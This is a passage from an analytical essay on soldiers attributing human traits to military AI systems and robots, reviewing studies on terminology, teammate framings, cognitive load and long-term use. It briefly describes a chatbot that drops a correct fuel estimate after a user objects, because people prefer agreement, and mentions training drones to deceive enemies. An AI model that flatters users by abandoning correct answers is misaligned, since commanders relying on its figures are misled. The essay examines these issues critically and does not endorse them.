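Replacement terms have their own problems. "Probabilistic automation" is so broad that it also describes a slot machine. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list several proposed replacements for "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's invented facts. One is "confabulation", but doctors use that word for patients who fill gaps in their memory with false stories, so it is hardly less human. Another is "mirage", which places the illusion in the user's mind rather than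 in the machine. Freire and colleagues think mental terms can still be useful if the writer makes clear that they describe what a system does and not a mind behind it.

Freire and colleagues report that Ibrahim and Cheng, using an automated measure, found human-like descriptions becoming more common in the abstracts of computer science papers. *AnthroScore* (2024), which introduced a measure of this kind, describes a "double bind" for people who work on language: human metaphors for language models encourage misconceptions, but the models often perform best when users address them as if they had human abilities. An engineer who spends the day writing instructions such as "think carefully" may find it hard to describe the results without using human terms.

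There is little direct evidence that changing the words used to describe an AI system changes what people believe about it. According to Freire and colleagues, Petersen and Almor found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affected how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. This matters to an army, which has to decide who is responsible for a bad strike. But the finding concerns blame, and it doesn't show that an operator who reads "labelling" in a manual will predict the system's mistakes any better.

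### Whether designers are immune

Technical knowledge should give designers some protection against attributing human traits to AI agents. But designers also have to repair systems whose rules nobody wrote, so they may feel a stronger need than most users to predict what those systems will do.

Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed. Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar criticism of today's researchers, who call the text that a model produces before its answer a "chain of thought". Freire and colleagues explain that this text is a generated sequence and may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues think the label has led even experts to overestimate models, and they prefer "intermediate computations". Johnson lists AI researchers' biases and limited knowledge among the reasons they describe their systems in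 human terms.

Designers, unlike users, have a financial motive to describe software in human terms. A company can sell "reasoning" more easily than "intermediate computations", and a researcher may find it easier to get a grant for a program that "understands". Some designers may therefore use these words without believing them. How they test their software would be better evidence of what they believe than their papers. A team that skips a test on snow-covered vehicles because its model "knows what a tank is" has let the word affect its engineering, while a team that runs the test anyway may be using the word only as a convenient label.

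### Designing machines for soldiers to read

Johnson writes that developers also encourage anthropomorphism deliberately, because they think it helps users cope with too much information, accept AI systems and cooperate with them.

*Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams* (Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval, 2021) makes the fullest case for giving AI agents human traits in armed forces. One of its examples is software that the Australian forces tested to help units deal with the confusion of battle. Digital characters with human bodies and voices give the units information and advice. Cappuccio and colleagues point out that text and graphs would have been easier to build, and infer that the designers wanted communication to feel natural.

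Their argument starts from the limits of attention. In what they call a "hot" scenario, such as a firefight, soldiers are in danger, must act quickly and rely on what they see and hear. They can't stop to interpret a status code, but they can read intentions from movement almost without effort, as drivers do. When a car slows and drifts towards the kerb, other drivers see that somebody is looking for a place to park, without thinking that the car itself wants to park.

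A self-driving vehicle that has learned from recordings of human drivers may move like them, so soldiers driving with it in a convoy could anticipate its movements as they do each other's. If its designers replaced these patterns with neutral, mechanical movement, the soldiers might have to guess what it would do next. For this reason, Cappuccio and colleagues regard seeing purposes in machines as a normal part of coordination. They want designers to use this tendency and armies to train soldiers for it, instead of treating it as an accident. They accept that soldiers can become attached to robots, but call the evidence that this leads to risky behaviour "scarce, merely anecdotal", and think monitoring and training could deal with the problem.

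They apply a lower standard to the benefits. They concede that evidence is also sparse on whether human-like movement would help a convoy, and fall back on common sense and the experience of car designers. Their argument also supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. A lorry's indicator shows everyone behind that it is about to turn, without a face, a voice or any human style of driving. Soldiers need to know early what a vehicle will do next, and a plain signal might show them that more reliably than a movement they have to interpret.

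An enemy can also interpret a drone's movements. Cappuccio and colleagues note that the ability to read a drone's intentions may decide a dogfight. Johnson suggests that forces could train AI systems to hide human-like cues or use them to deceive. A drone that swerves like a nervous pilot might draw an opponent into a trap, but its own side would then have to learn not to trust that cue.

### What the experiments on human-like robots found

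Researchers have tested human-like design many times outside armed forces. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) pooled the results of 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, in a meta-analysis. The studies covered robots with human-like appearance, movement or ways of communicating, and robots that were only described in human terms. These features had a positive effect overall, but not on perceived safety or on how well people performed tasks.

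The benefits also depended on the robot's purpose. Eileen Roesler, who led the study, said in IO+'s *Robots may be better than humans* that human-like features consistently helped in social settings, such as care. The team found no benefit in service settings and only a few in industrial ones. Roesler said this is because people expect an industrial robot to be more precise than a person, but if it looks human, they expect it to make mistakes as people do. Adding eyes that look around at random can therefore affect how reliable the robot seems.

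Roesler thinks a robot's human features should accurately reflect what it can do. Someone who sees eyes and a mouth expects the robot to see and talk. Roesler gives the example of a hospital robot that delivers medicine but has no arm to press the lift button. A pleasant human voice would be useful because the robot needs to ask somebody for help.

Many military robots have more in common with factory robots than with care robots. A bomb-disposal team needs a gripper that goes exactly where the operator sends it, and a friendly face would not help with that. A robot that comforts a wounded soldier during evacuation might be different. The results are less clear for the convoy, because Cappuccio and colleagues are interested in one particular kind of movement, and an average over heads, voices, names and gestures is weak evidence about its effect. But the meta-analysis is evidence against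 adding human features to military machines in the general belief that they improve teamwork.

In 2021, Cappuccio and colleagues expected anthropomorphism to matter little in "cold" scenarios, where staff work at desks and have time to think. They reasoned that people respond automatically to a machine mainly when they see it move and act. ChatGPT later exposed people at desks to a different human cue, fluent language.

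### How chatbots come to write like people

A language model starts as a program that predicts text. Engineers run enormous amounts of text through it and adjust its numbers to make the actual next word, or piece of a word, more probable at each point. People wrote most of that text, and in it they say what they did, wanted and felt. A model that predicts it well can continue a letter of condolence in a sympathetic tone, because such letters are usually sympathetic.

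At this stage the model might continue a question with three more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers. As in any dialogue, the assistant's lines are in the first person, so the model also produces "I". In another common step, people compare possible replies, and developers adjust the model to make the kind those people prefer more likely. If people prefer warmth, politeness and agreement, the model will produce more of all three.

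A chatbot's human manner is partly design and partly a by-product of the text it learned from. It can produce a sentence such as "I understand how frustrating this must be" without anyone writing it into the program. But developers choose the sample conversations and decide which replies to reward, so they could train it to sound less human. Even a disclaimer can make a chatbot sound human. *AnthroScore* points out that ChatGPT often produced variants of "I am a language model", which tells users they are not dealing with a person but still uses "I".

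A chatbot's deference may mislead soldiers more than its sympathy does. Suppose a lieutenant questions a chatbot's estimate of the fuel a convoy needs, and the chatbot apologises and gives a lower figure. If a supply sergeant did this, the lieutenant could reasonably infer that the sergeant had checked the sum and found a mistake. But the chatbot may have apologised because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and its first figure may have been right.

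Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of speech in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They had simulated users hold long conversations with several leading models, and looked for 14 kinds of human-like behaviour. All the models behaved similarly, often using the first person and building a relationship with the user, for instance by expressing empathy or approving of what the user had said. In a separate study with 1,101 people, the researchers confirmed that such behaviour predicted how human a chatbot seemed to its users.

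Most of the behaviours first appeared after several exchanges, so an official who tests a chatbot with single questions before buying it would miss much of what soldiers will meet in daily use. The models in the study are older than those now on GenAI.mil, so its exact results may no longer hold.

Freire and colleagues call the effect on users "linguistic pareidolia". Pareidolia is seeing a face in a cloud or a power socket. They argue that people similarly see a mind behind coherent and responsive sentences, even if they know a computer produced them. Until recently, it was safe to infer a mind from such sentences. Descartes thought that the ability to use words appropriately in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and for more than three centuries no machine could do it.

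The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, but lasts through long conversations with a modern model. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance may only strengthen the illusion. Either way, a soldier talking to a modern chatbot gets fewer reminders that it is a program than ELIZA's users did.

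People's willingness to follow a chatbot's advice varies with the human traits they see in it. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, described by Freire and colleagues, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice. Those who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to, and those who saw it as more conscious were not more likely to. The study can't show that these attributions caused people to accept the advice, because people who had received good advice from ChatGPT before might both rate it as intelligent and follow it again.

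If the pattern holds for soldiers, removing sympathetic phrases from a military chatbot would make it sound less human but might not make staff check its work more carefully. A confident, well-organised answer makes a chatbot look competent even without the word "I" or any expression of feeling.

Senior officers have adopted the language of friendship too. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "Chat and I are really close lately", according to *Business Insider*. He meant ChatGPT, which he used to help him make better decisions as a commander. The remark describes a relationship, not a mental state, and he may well have been joking. But a general's staff hear such remarks, and a captain may find it harder to point out an error in ChatGPT's analysis if the commander has called it a close companion.

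### Tool, subordinate or teammate

Armed forces also choose official words for AI systems, and each word suggests a different way of working with them. "Tool" is the most cautious. It implies that the person using the system is responsible for the result. It also makes the system easy to replace, since a broken tool is only a financial loss.

Nichols objects that people "use" tools, while the Department of Defense wins by commanding forces. In Nichols's view, commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates, learn from test records what each can do, and assign it tasks within those limits. The proposal is modeled on human command but leaves out one of its main features, because an army can court-martial a human subordinate but not an agent. Nichols mentions a British officer who went further and suggested promoting a robot to corporal, with humans under its command.

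The argument for calling a machine a "teammate" depends on how much it does by itself. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. They think the popular demand for "meaningful human control" over military AI assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who manage every step. They write that machines' roles are shifting "from tools to teammates" as the machines become more capable and familiar, and that people should command them rather than control them.

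"Teammate" describes a drone better than "tool" in one respect, because a pilot can give the drone a task and attend to other things while its software makes choices the pilot doesn't see. But mission command also depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and a duty to show initiative, and Hepworth and colleagues found that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts. A lieutenant who departs from the plan can later explain why the commander's purpose required it, and be punished if the explanation is bad. Calling a drone a teammate does not make it able to answer for its choices in this way.

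The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality distracts people from designing suitable rules of engagement. If a drone holds fire near a school, somebody may have programmed a minimum distance from schools, or the software may have failed to identify the target. An officer who praises the drone's judgement may never ask which happened, and so may not discover that neither would protect a hospital.

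### The machine as a working dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes the military dog as a model for AI systems that falls between tool and human colleague. Nobody can see why a dog does what it does, and even a well-trained dog can disobey. Soldiers still work with dogs because each dog has a handler who knows it well and is responsible for what it does. Wood wants soldiers to see themselves as handlers of opaque AI systems rather than users.

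The proposal gives familiarity more weight than technical explanation. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about animal behaviour. Owners can sense that something is wrong with their dog before they can say what, and Wood thinks tank crews develop a similar feeling for their vehicles. Under the proposal, handlers would therefore work with an AI system while engineers are still training it, trying to trick it and break it to see which mistakes it makes. They would stay with it during repairs and have some say in its retraining. In combat they would decide whether to let it act, as a dog handler decides when to take off the muzzle.

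Such experience would plausibly help soldiers judge when a system is likely to fail, without requiring them to believe it has feelings. But dogs learn slowly and keep the same body, whereas an update can change an AI system overnight. The handler's feel for the old version may then be worse than none, because the handler will trust it. Wood recognises other differences. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement, while software fails because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference. A fault in networked software can also spread to many vehicles at once, unlike a dog's mistake.

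Attachment is the greatest difficulty, because a handler who loves a dog will not want to lose it, while armies buy robots partly so that robots are lost instead of people. Wood cites a 2009 press story about a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Cappuccio and colleagues find this kind of anecdote unconvincing. But Wood's argument holds even if such rescues are rare, since a single one would defeat the purpose of sending a robot. He wants training to treat the replaceability of machines as "a central tenet".

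Wood's technical solution is to separate the software from the vehicle. Handlers would get to know one AI program, and if the enemy destroyed its vehicle, engineers could move the program into a new one. This might work for a drone whose software has a copy elsewhere. It could also encourage the idea that Wood wants to limit, since a handler who sees the same "partner" return in one vehicle after another has good reason to think of it as more than equipment.

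Wood says that AI systems are not agents in the full sense and that machines only execute processes, but he concludes that soldiers should still view them as teammates and not as tools. He thinks this would lead handlers to respect a system's unpredictability while remembering that they are in charge. This would be hard for a tired soldier, who would have to think of the machine as a partner while planning with it and as expendable when sending it into a minefield.

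Wood and the supporters of "teammate" therefore agree on the word more than it first appears. They differ over which relationship soldiers should have in mind when they use it and how firmly training should limit the bond. Cappuccio and colleagues would let designers encourage the tendency to see purposes in machines and correct any bad effects later, whereas Wood would build in limits from the start. Wood's approach seems safer for a machine that armies expect to lose, because preventing a crew's attachment is probably easier than undoing it.

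Nobody seems to have tested these words on soldiers who then worked with the same machine. The nearest evidence is the desert-survival experiment by Nass, Fogg and Moon, in which a shared evaluation mattered but a team label did not. The official word may therefore matter less than either side in this dispute assumes.

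## Why the attribution survives pressure and long use

Wood proposes seeing a machine as both a partner and expendable, but this takes attention, and soldiers in combat have little to spare. If seeing a machine as a machine also takes attention, soldiers would attribute human traits to it most readily when a mistake would do the most harm. Psychologists have tested this idea mainly on young civilians, who watched or worked with robots while trying to remember a pattern or a number.

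### What operational pressure consists of

Operational pressure includes several conditions, which may have different effects. Cognitive load is the share of a person's working memory and attention that current tasks take up, as when an operator steers a robot while remembering a grid reference. Time pressure leaves less time to decide, and threat causes fear. Fatigue and isolation build up more slowly, over nights without sleep and months away from home.

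Cognitive load is the only one of these that researchers have studied closely with robots. The main experiments on time pressure were about human actions and natural phenomena, and later researchers have disputed what they show. But time pressure is a current problem for armed forces. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. An analyst who has only a few seconds for each target is under time pressure even when not under fire.

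The evidence on threat is indirect. *We Do Not Anthropomorphize a Robot Based Only on Its Cover* (2023), a review of 134 experiments, concludes that anthropomorphism gives anxious people a greater sense of control, which suggests that frightened soldiers would anthropomorphize more. But when experimenters frightened people with a film clip, the clip did not increase anthropomorphism the way loneliness did.

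There is even less evidence for fatigue as an explanation. In the closest finding, Bègue and colleagues found that drunk people judged more of other people's actions to be intentional. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, point out that alcohol impairs several mental functions at once, so the result doesn't show which one matters. A soldier who hasn't slept for two nights may have some of the same impairments, but that is a guess. Loneliness is only weakly linked to anthropomorphism, and bomb-disposal crews were not isolated.

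### The argument from cognitive load

The case that pressure preserves the attribution has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When people watch a machine act, they first interpret its behaviour socially, in terms of what it wants or intends.
2. Replacing that interpretation with a mechanical one takes mental effort.
3. Cognitive load uses up the capacity for that effort.
4. People under load will therefore attribute human traits to machines at least as much as they otherwise would, and probably more.

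Brain research provides some of the support for the idea that people start with a social interpretation. The regions people use to understand each other overlap with the default network, which is active at rest, and some researchers infer that social thinking is the mind's normal state. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes contrary evidence from a scanning study in which participants interacted with a person, a robot and a computer program. Only the person activated the areas involved in thinking about other minds. Waytz and colleagues did find more activity in one of these areas for unpredictable gadgets than for predictable ones, but they did not compare gadgets with people.

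The argument also depends on people having a mechanical explanation to switch to. A recruit who knows nothing about laser scanners will say that a supply vehicle is wary of tall grass whether or not the recruit is busy. A mechanic knows how grass reflects the scanner's beam, but needs a moment to remember it. Load should therefore affect the mechanic more than the recruit, and under heavy load a trained operator might talk and think much like a beginner. If so, experiments on students with no technical knowledge of a robot may understate how much pressure affects trained soldiers.

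### Watching a robot with a pattern in mind

*Cognitive load increases anthropomorphism of humanoid robot* (Spatola and Chaminade, 2022) reports three experiments that varied people's cognitive load while they watched an active robot. The first two suggested that switching from a social view of the robot to a physical one requires mental resources, so people under load were less able to suppress the human interpretation. In the third, participants considered either what the robot was doing or why. Focusing on why pushed them towards a human interpretation and changed the effect of load.

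A second set of experiments separates the steps more clearly. *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) used short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each story came with a mental description, such as "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball", and a mechanical one, such as "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements". Participants chose the description that fitted better, and the researchers recorded their choices and response times.

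In the first experiment, which involved no memory task, 79 people saw one description with the story and the other afterwards, then decided whether to keep the first or change to the second. They took about 155 milliseconds longer to give up a mental description than to keep it. After a mechanical description, keeping and changing took about the same time. Changing from mechanical to mental was about 374 milliseconds faster than changing the other way. This fits the idea that a mental description comes easily and takes effort to abandon. But participants changed their minds about equally often whichever description they saw first.

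The other three experiments, each with 72 participants, added mental load. Participants memorised a pattern of black and white squares and later judged whether a second pattern matched it. The pattern was complex in half the trials and simple in the rest. The experiments differed in when participants had to keep the pattern in mind, so comparing them could show whether load affects how people see the robot's action or how they choose words for it afterwards.

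| When people held the pattern in mind | How much faster they chose mental descriptions | Effect of the complex pattern on what they chose |
|---|---|---|
| While watching and choosing | 207 ms with a complex pattern; no reliable difference with a simple one | None |
| Only while choosing | No reliable difference with either pattern | None |
| Only while watching | 403 ms with a complex pattern; no reliable difference with a simple one | Slightly more mental descriptions |

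Load mattered only while people were watching the robot. Once they had formed an impression, a hard memory task no longer affected the speed or the outcome of their choice. Spatola and colleagues conclude that load acts early, while people are still working out what they have seen. If this holds for soldiers, radio traffic would not change an operator's existing understanding of a drone's manoeuvre, but it would make an operator who first saw the manoeuvre during the traffic more likely to think of it as a decision.

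The results are weaker evidence for persistence than they first appear, because the argument is about what people think and most of the effects were on speed. A soldier who takes a fifth of a second longer can still reach the right explanation. Only the last experiment found that load changed which description people chose, by about five percentage points, and that result barely reached statistical significance. When the researchers combined speed and choice in that experiment into a single score, the effect of load was no longer significant. They had said in advance that they were mainly interested in speed, since they expected people to be able to correct a first impression.

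The times also don't capture first impressions directly. In the three experiments with load, the program ignored key presses for the first three seconds after the descriptions appeared, to allow for differences in reading speed. Someone who decided after one second therefore looked the same as someone who decided after three. In the experiment where load came only at the end, mental descriptions were not reliably faster, even with a simple pattern. If people always interpreted the robot socially first, those descriptions should have been faster there too.

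The memory task was fairly mild. In a pretest, people correctly recalled 81% of the simple patterns and 71% of the complex ones, a much smaller difference in difficulty than between working in a quiet command post and in a firefight. A heavier load might have a stronger effect. But Spatola and colleagues tested only iCub, a robot with a face, arms and a childlike body, which may suggest a mind more readily than a drone or a tracked vehicle does.

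### Working beside a robot arm

Soldiers work with machines as well as watch them. In the 2024 conference paper *Effects of Cognitive Load Variation on Anthropomorphism*, Rais, Kühnlenz and Kühnlenz studied 32 people working with an industrial robot arm. Each person put a Lego brick on one of two trays, alternating between them, and the arm picked it up and returned it. They did two rounds of about a minute each, one with nothing else to do and one while remembering an eight-digit number. After each round they rated how demanding the task had been and how sociable, alive, disturbing and capable of agency the robot seemed, with agency meaning that it had its own beliefs, thoughts and intentions.

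While remembering the number, people who reported a higher load also tended to rate the arm as more sociable and more alive, but load was not significantly related to their ratings of its agency. In the round without the number, load was not significantly related to any of the ratings.

This is a correlation between two sets of answers from the same people. Rais and colleagues confirmed that remembering the number increased load, but they did not report whether the arm seemed more human in that round than in the other. The study therefore doesn't show that giving someone more to do makes a robot seem more human. Participants who found the arm sociable may have put more effort into working with it and so reported a higher load. The correlation could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything. The researchers ran at least 16 tests across the scales and the two rounds, so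 the link with seeming alive (p = .04) could easily be chance. The link with sociability was stronger (p = .002).

The missing link with agency matters most for military teams. Soldiers may enjoy working with a robot they find pleasant or lively, but if they think it has intentions, they will use those to predict what it will do. A drone operator who believes the drone has understood the plan may not check whether it has the right coordinates. Rais and colleagues suggest that the agency questions suit a robot arm poorly, since it does so little that looks like thinking. They may be right, in which case the study could not test the claim about agency, but that would not be evidence for the claim.

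Related studies complicate the result. In *Subjective task-load influences anthropomorphism during cooperative human and robot hand movements*, Kaya and Kühnlenz mounted a robot in two ways, expecting one to interfere more with a person's own movements. People who found the task more demanding rated the robot as more human-like and more alive, though this was again a correlation. In *Towards the Impact of Negative Attitudes towards Robots*, a follow-up to the Lego study, Rais, Kühnlenz and Kühnlenz (2026) found that the link between load and human traits differed significantly between people with different levels of hostility to robots, which they write puts the earlier results into perspective. An army includes both enthusiasts and people who resent the new equipment, so an average across all of them might describe neither group well.

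Cognitive load may also reduce trust. In the exploratory study *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), people played a pair-matching game with either Pepper, a humanoid robot, or Husky, a non-humanoid one. The higher their cognitive load, the less they trusted their robot partner. If both findings hold, a busy soldier could see a robot as more alive and yet rely on it less. An army that measured only trust would then miss that soldiers were attributing more human traits to the robot.

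### Time pressure and the finger that moved

The idea that people assume intentions first was applied to human actions before it was applied to robots. In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) gave people sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and asked whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident. People who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" more often. Rosset inferred that everyone starts by assuming intention and needs time to consider an accident.

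In *The human function compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) extended the method to nature. Students judged explanations such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life", which gives the sun a purpose that science does not support. Students under time pressure accepted more of these explanations than students without it. This evidence is closer to the case of machines, since the sun is not a person. But people can think a thing has a purpose without thinking it has intentions, as they do with a bridge.

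Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, challenged this interpretation with two large online studies. They found that the method's usual practice of excluding some participants left groups that were not comparable. They also found that hurried people accepted more explanations that were objectively false, which was enough to explain the difference. The data did not support the assumption that people accept a purpose without effort and need effort to reject one.

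If haste reveals a hidden belief that things have purposes, a hurried analyst will start to see intentions in targeting software. But if haste mainly makes people accept false statements, the analyst will accept a wrong grid reference as readily as a remark that the software "suspects" a lorry. The second problem looks more like automation bias than anthropomorphism.

Time pressure also makes people anxious, which is another drawback of using it as a test. Eisenkoeck and colleagues therefore loaded people's memory directly. Participants watched a video of a finger pressing down a key and said whether the person had moved it or a mechanism had pulled it. The experimenters told them to expect both, but showed the same video every time, in which a mechanism pulled the finger. Some participants had nothing to remember, some had to remember one digit and others six.

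People in all the groups tended to see intention where there was none. In the first experiment, with 42 people, those with nothing to remember called the movement intentional 62% of the time, those remembering one digit 65% and those remembering six digits 62%. In the second, with 323 people online, the figures were 59%, 61% and 63%. The second set rises with memory load, as the argument predicts, but differences that small could easily be chance. People with a larger working memory were also not reliably better at resisting the impression of intention, though they should be if resisting it uses working memory.

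Part of the argument still holds, because people leaned towards seeing intention even without any mental load. The experiment casts doubt only on the idea that mental effort normally keeps this tendency in check. It also tested judgments about human fingers, which people know usually move on purpose, and they have no such experience with robots. Eisenkoeck and colleagues add that remembering digits may be the wrong kind of load, because judging intentions is a social task and a second social task might interfere with it more. A platoon leader who has to calm a frightened soldier while watching a drone is under that kind of load.

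Load can even reduce thinking about minds. According to Spatola and colleagues, Spunt and Lieberman found that when people deliberately tried to work out someone's goals and intentions, the related brain activity fell as load increased. An operator who deliberately thinks about what a drone "wants" may therefore do so less when busy. Load would then make the operator more likely to remark quickly that the drone is nervous, but not more likely to make a careful prediction from that idea.

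Overall, the experiments indicate that load does not remove the tendency to attribute human traits to machines, and that it can make mental descriptions come to mind faster. The evidence that load makes people attribute more intentions to machines is weak. Such an increase may not be needed to explain why the habit persists, since the habit only has to survive pressure.

### What keeps the habit going in quiet periods

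Armies spend most of their time training, waiting and maintaining equipment, so mental load cannot explain why soldiers attribute human traits to machines on calm days. One reason may be that doing so makes people feel they understand the machine, as Waytz and colleagues found. Soldiers get that feeling immediately, but they may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether the machine behaves as they predicted.

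Mental explanations of a robot's behavior are also easy to adjust. Suppose an operator decides that a patrol robot is shy of crowds, and it stops in a busy market as expected. The next day it drives through a crowd without stopping, and the operator says it is getting braver. Later it stops in an empty street, and the operator says it is still upset from the market. Each remark sounds reasonable, but together they could fit anything the robot did. An engineer who thought the robot stopped whenever more than ten people were in view would have had to give up that idea when it drove through the crowd.

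Zlotowski and colleagues report two similar proposals from researchers on religion. People may notice events that confirm an attribution and overlook those that don't, and human interpretations of the world may be hard to challenge. Beliefs about robots should be easier to test than beliefs about gods, since a crew can drive a robot through a crowd twenty times and count how often it stops. But a crew that sees the robot as shy is unlikely to think it needs testing.

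A soldier's own decisions may also affect the traits they see in a machine. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) analysed data from a reconnaissance task that people carried out with a robot, and found that their own choices influenced the traits they attributed to it, including benevolence and integrity. The data could not show which mental process was responsible, but people may justify their choices afterwards. A team leader who has followed a drone's route all week has some reason to think well of its judgement, because otherwise they would have to admit to a week of careless decisions. If people do justify their choices this way, relying on a machine could strengthen the attribution without any new evidence about the machine.

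Software updates can undo what soldiers have learned. A crew may know from experience that its supply vehicle stops at camouflage nets. If an update changes how the vehicle classifies obstacles, so that it drives through nets and stops at hanging cables, the crew can no longer predict its behavior. By the reasoning of Waytz and colleagues, the crew should then attribute more human traits to it, perhaps calling it reckless. Older equipment seldom restarts the process like this, because a rifle that a soldier mastered ten years ago still works the same way. No experiment has yet followed a crew through an update, and one that came with a clear list of changes might do much less to renew the habit.

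Human terms are also short. "It thinks the trailer's a tank" takes six words, while "The classifier gave its highest score for 'tank' to the part of the image that contains the trailer" takes eighteen, and nobody will say that on a busy radio channel. From the short sentence, the listener also learns most of what matters, which is that the machine is wrong and how. A crew could therefore go on saying "thinks" for years because it works, whatever its members believe about the machine.

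But crews can be brief without a mental verb. "False tank on the trailer" is even shorter. Armed forces already teach brevity codes for air operations, such as "bingo" for only enough fuel left to get home, and could do the same for common software errors. If crews learned such a code and still said "it thinks", convenience would not be the whole explanation.

### What happens over months of use

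The three-factor theory implies that people should become less likely to attribute human traits to a machine as they learn how it behaves and can predict it more easily. Of the theory's three factors, only the need for company could explain why the habit would grow over time, since months away from home may make a soldier lonelier.

Lemaignan, Fink and Dillenbourg (2014), in *The Cognitive Correlates of Anthropomorphism*, proposed a more detailed account of how the attribution changes over time. In Spatola and colleagues' summary of the underlying model, the robot seems especially human at first because it is new, users know little about it and they want to work well with it. As users get to know the robot, it seems less complex and they attribute fewer human traits to it. The attribution then settles at a level that depends on the robot, the user and the situation.

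That final level need not be zero, so the model is compatible with a habit that lasts for years. This also makes the model hard to refute, because it would fit both a crew that attributes many human traits after a year and a crew that attributes none. The model's prediction about timing is more useful. If it is right, a study that lasts one afternoon measures people near the peak and overstates how much soldiers will attribute human traits to the machine in the third month of a deployment. An update that makes the machine unfamiliar again might return them to the first phase.

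Spatola and colleagues call the decline "inevitable" and expect the attribution of mental states to fall in the same way. They cite long-term studies of robots, including a field trial with children by Kanda and colleagues, and describe falling interest in the robot as one of the most common results. But losing interest in a robot is different from ceasing to see intentions in it. Someone can find a colleague boring without doubting that the colleague has a mind. People who get bored with a social robot can also usually stop using it, whereas a soldier has to keep working with the one the army issued.

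Direct evidence on the effect of experience is mixed. *We Do Not Anthropomorphize a Robot Based Only on Its Cover* cites a study in which people with more experience of robots were less inclined to anthropomorphise them, as the theory predicts. Zlotowski and colleagues mention evidence that merely interacting with a robot can make people anthropomorphise it more. Both could be true, since a short first meeting may reveal signs of life that a photograph doesn't show, and long use may then reveal the robot's limits.

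Chatbots are harder for the theory to explain. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 American adults about ChatGPT and found that more frequent users tended to attribute more consciousness to it. If use alone helped people understand the software better, frequent users should have attributed less. But a survey at one point in time can't show that use caused the difference, because people who already see a mind in a chatbot may enjoy talking to it more. Their later study with Birch examined who accepts a chatbot's advice, not how the same user changes over time.

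People may also learn different things from using robots and chatbots. An operator who drives a bomb-disposal robot every day sees its motors strain, its cable snag and its picture freeze, and learns from each fault something about how the robot works. A staff officer who asks a chatbot for summaries every day sees only fluent text. The officer gets better at writing requests but may learn nothing about why the replies come out as they do. On the three-factor theory, the effect of use depends on how much mechanical knowledge it provides, and hours of use are a poor measure of that. This would explain why familiarity seems to reduce the attribution for some machines and not for others, though nobody has compared the two kinds of user directly.

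Knowing how a robot works doesn't always change how people talk about it. The experienced bomb-disposal operators Carpenter studied called their robots tools but often spoke of them as if they were alive. Crew rituals could keep such language going even among people who would never defend it as a belief. Their example also suggests that "fading" needs a more exact definition, since someone might lose the belief within a week but keep using the words for a whole career.

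### Whether training and explanation can change it

Whether teaching soldiers how their machines work would help under pressure depends on why mental load makes people more likely to attribute human traits to machines. If people always start with a social interpretation and correct it with effort, training gives them a correction that they may be too busy to use. In that case, a mechanic who understands laser scanners would still call the vehicle wary in the middle of an attack.

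Eisenkoeck and colleagues suggest a more hopeful possibility, that first impressions may themselves develop with knowledge and exposure, so that some people immediately see an unintended action as unintended. Soldiers already drill clearing a jammed rifle until they can do it without thinking. An operator who had watched a vehicle stop at tall grass a hundred times, with its laser readings on a screen, might recognize a blocked beam as quickly as a recruit sees caution. Load would then matter much less, because the operator would have no mistaken impression to correct.

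Spatola and colleagues found that load affected participants only while they were forming an impression of the robot's action, so explaining a drone's behavior in a briefing before a mission should work better than in a message during it. An operator who has seen recordings of the drone's usual evasive turns, and has learned what triggers them, already has an interpretation when the drone turns. A pop-up that explains the turn during a fight adds to the load while the operator is still forming an impression. This is an inference from picture stories about a humanoid robot, but armies could test it cheaply.

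Instructors' questions may also reinforce the habit. When Spatola and Chaminade had people think about why a robot was acting, the focus on its intentions pushed them towards a human interpretation. If an instructor asks after an exercise, "Why did it turn back?", the crew may answer that it was afraid or cautious. The question "What did it detect before it turned?" can have the same correct answer, but it directs the crew to the sensor log.

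None of these experiments trained people and then tested whether the training worked, so they only give reasons to expect certain results. Researchers running a proper trial would also have to specify what they were trying to change. Beliefs are the easiest to measure with a questionnaire, but bomb-disposal operators already give the approved answer when asked what they believe. Words are easy to record, and an officer can order a crew to stop saying "she", but the crew may still expect the robot to be careful. Petersen and Almor's finding suggests that words can affect blame, but it doesn't show that they affect how an operator handles a machine.

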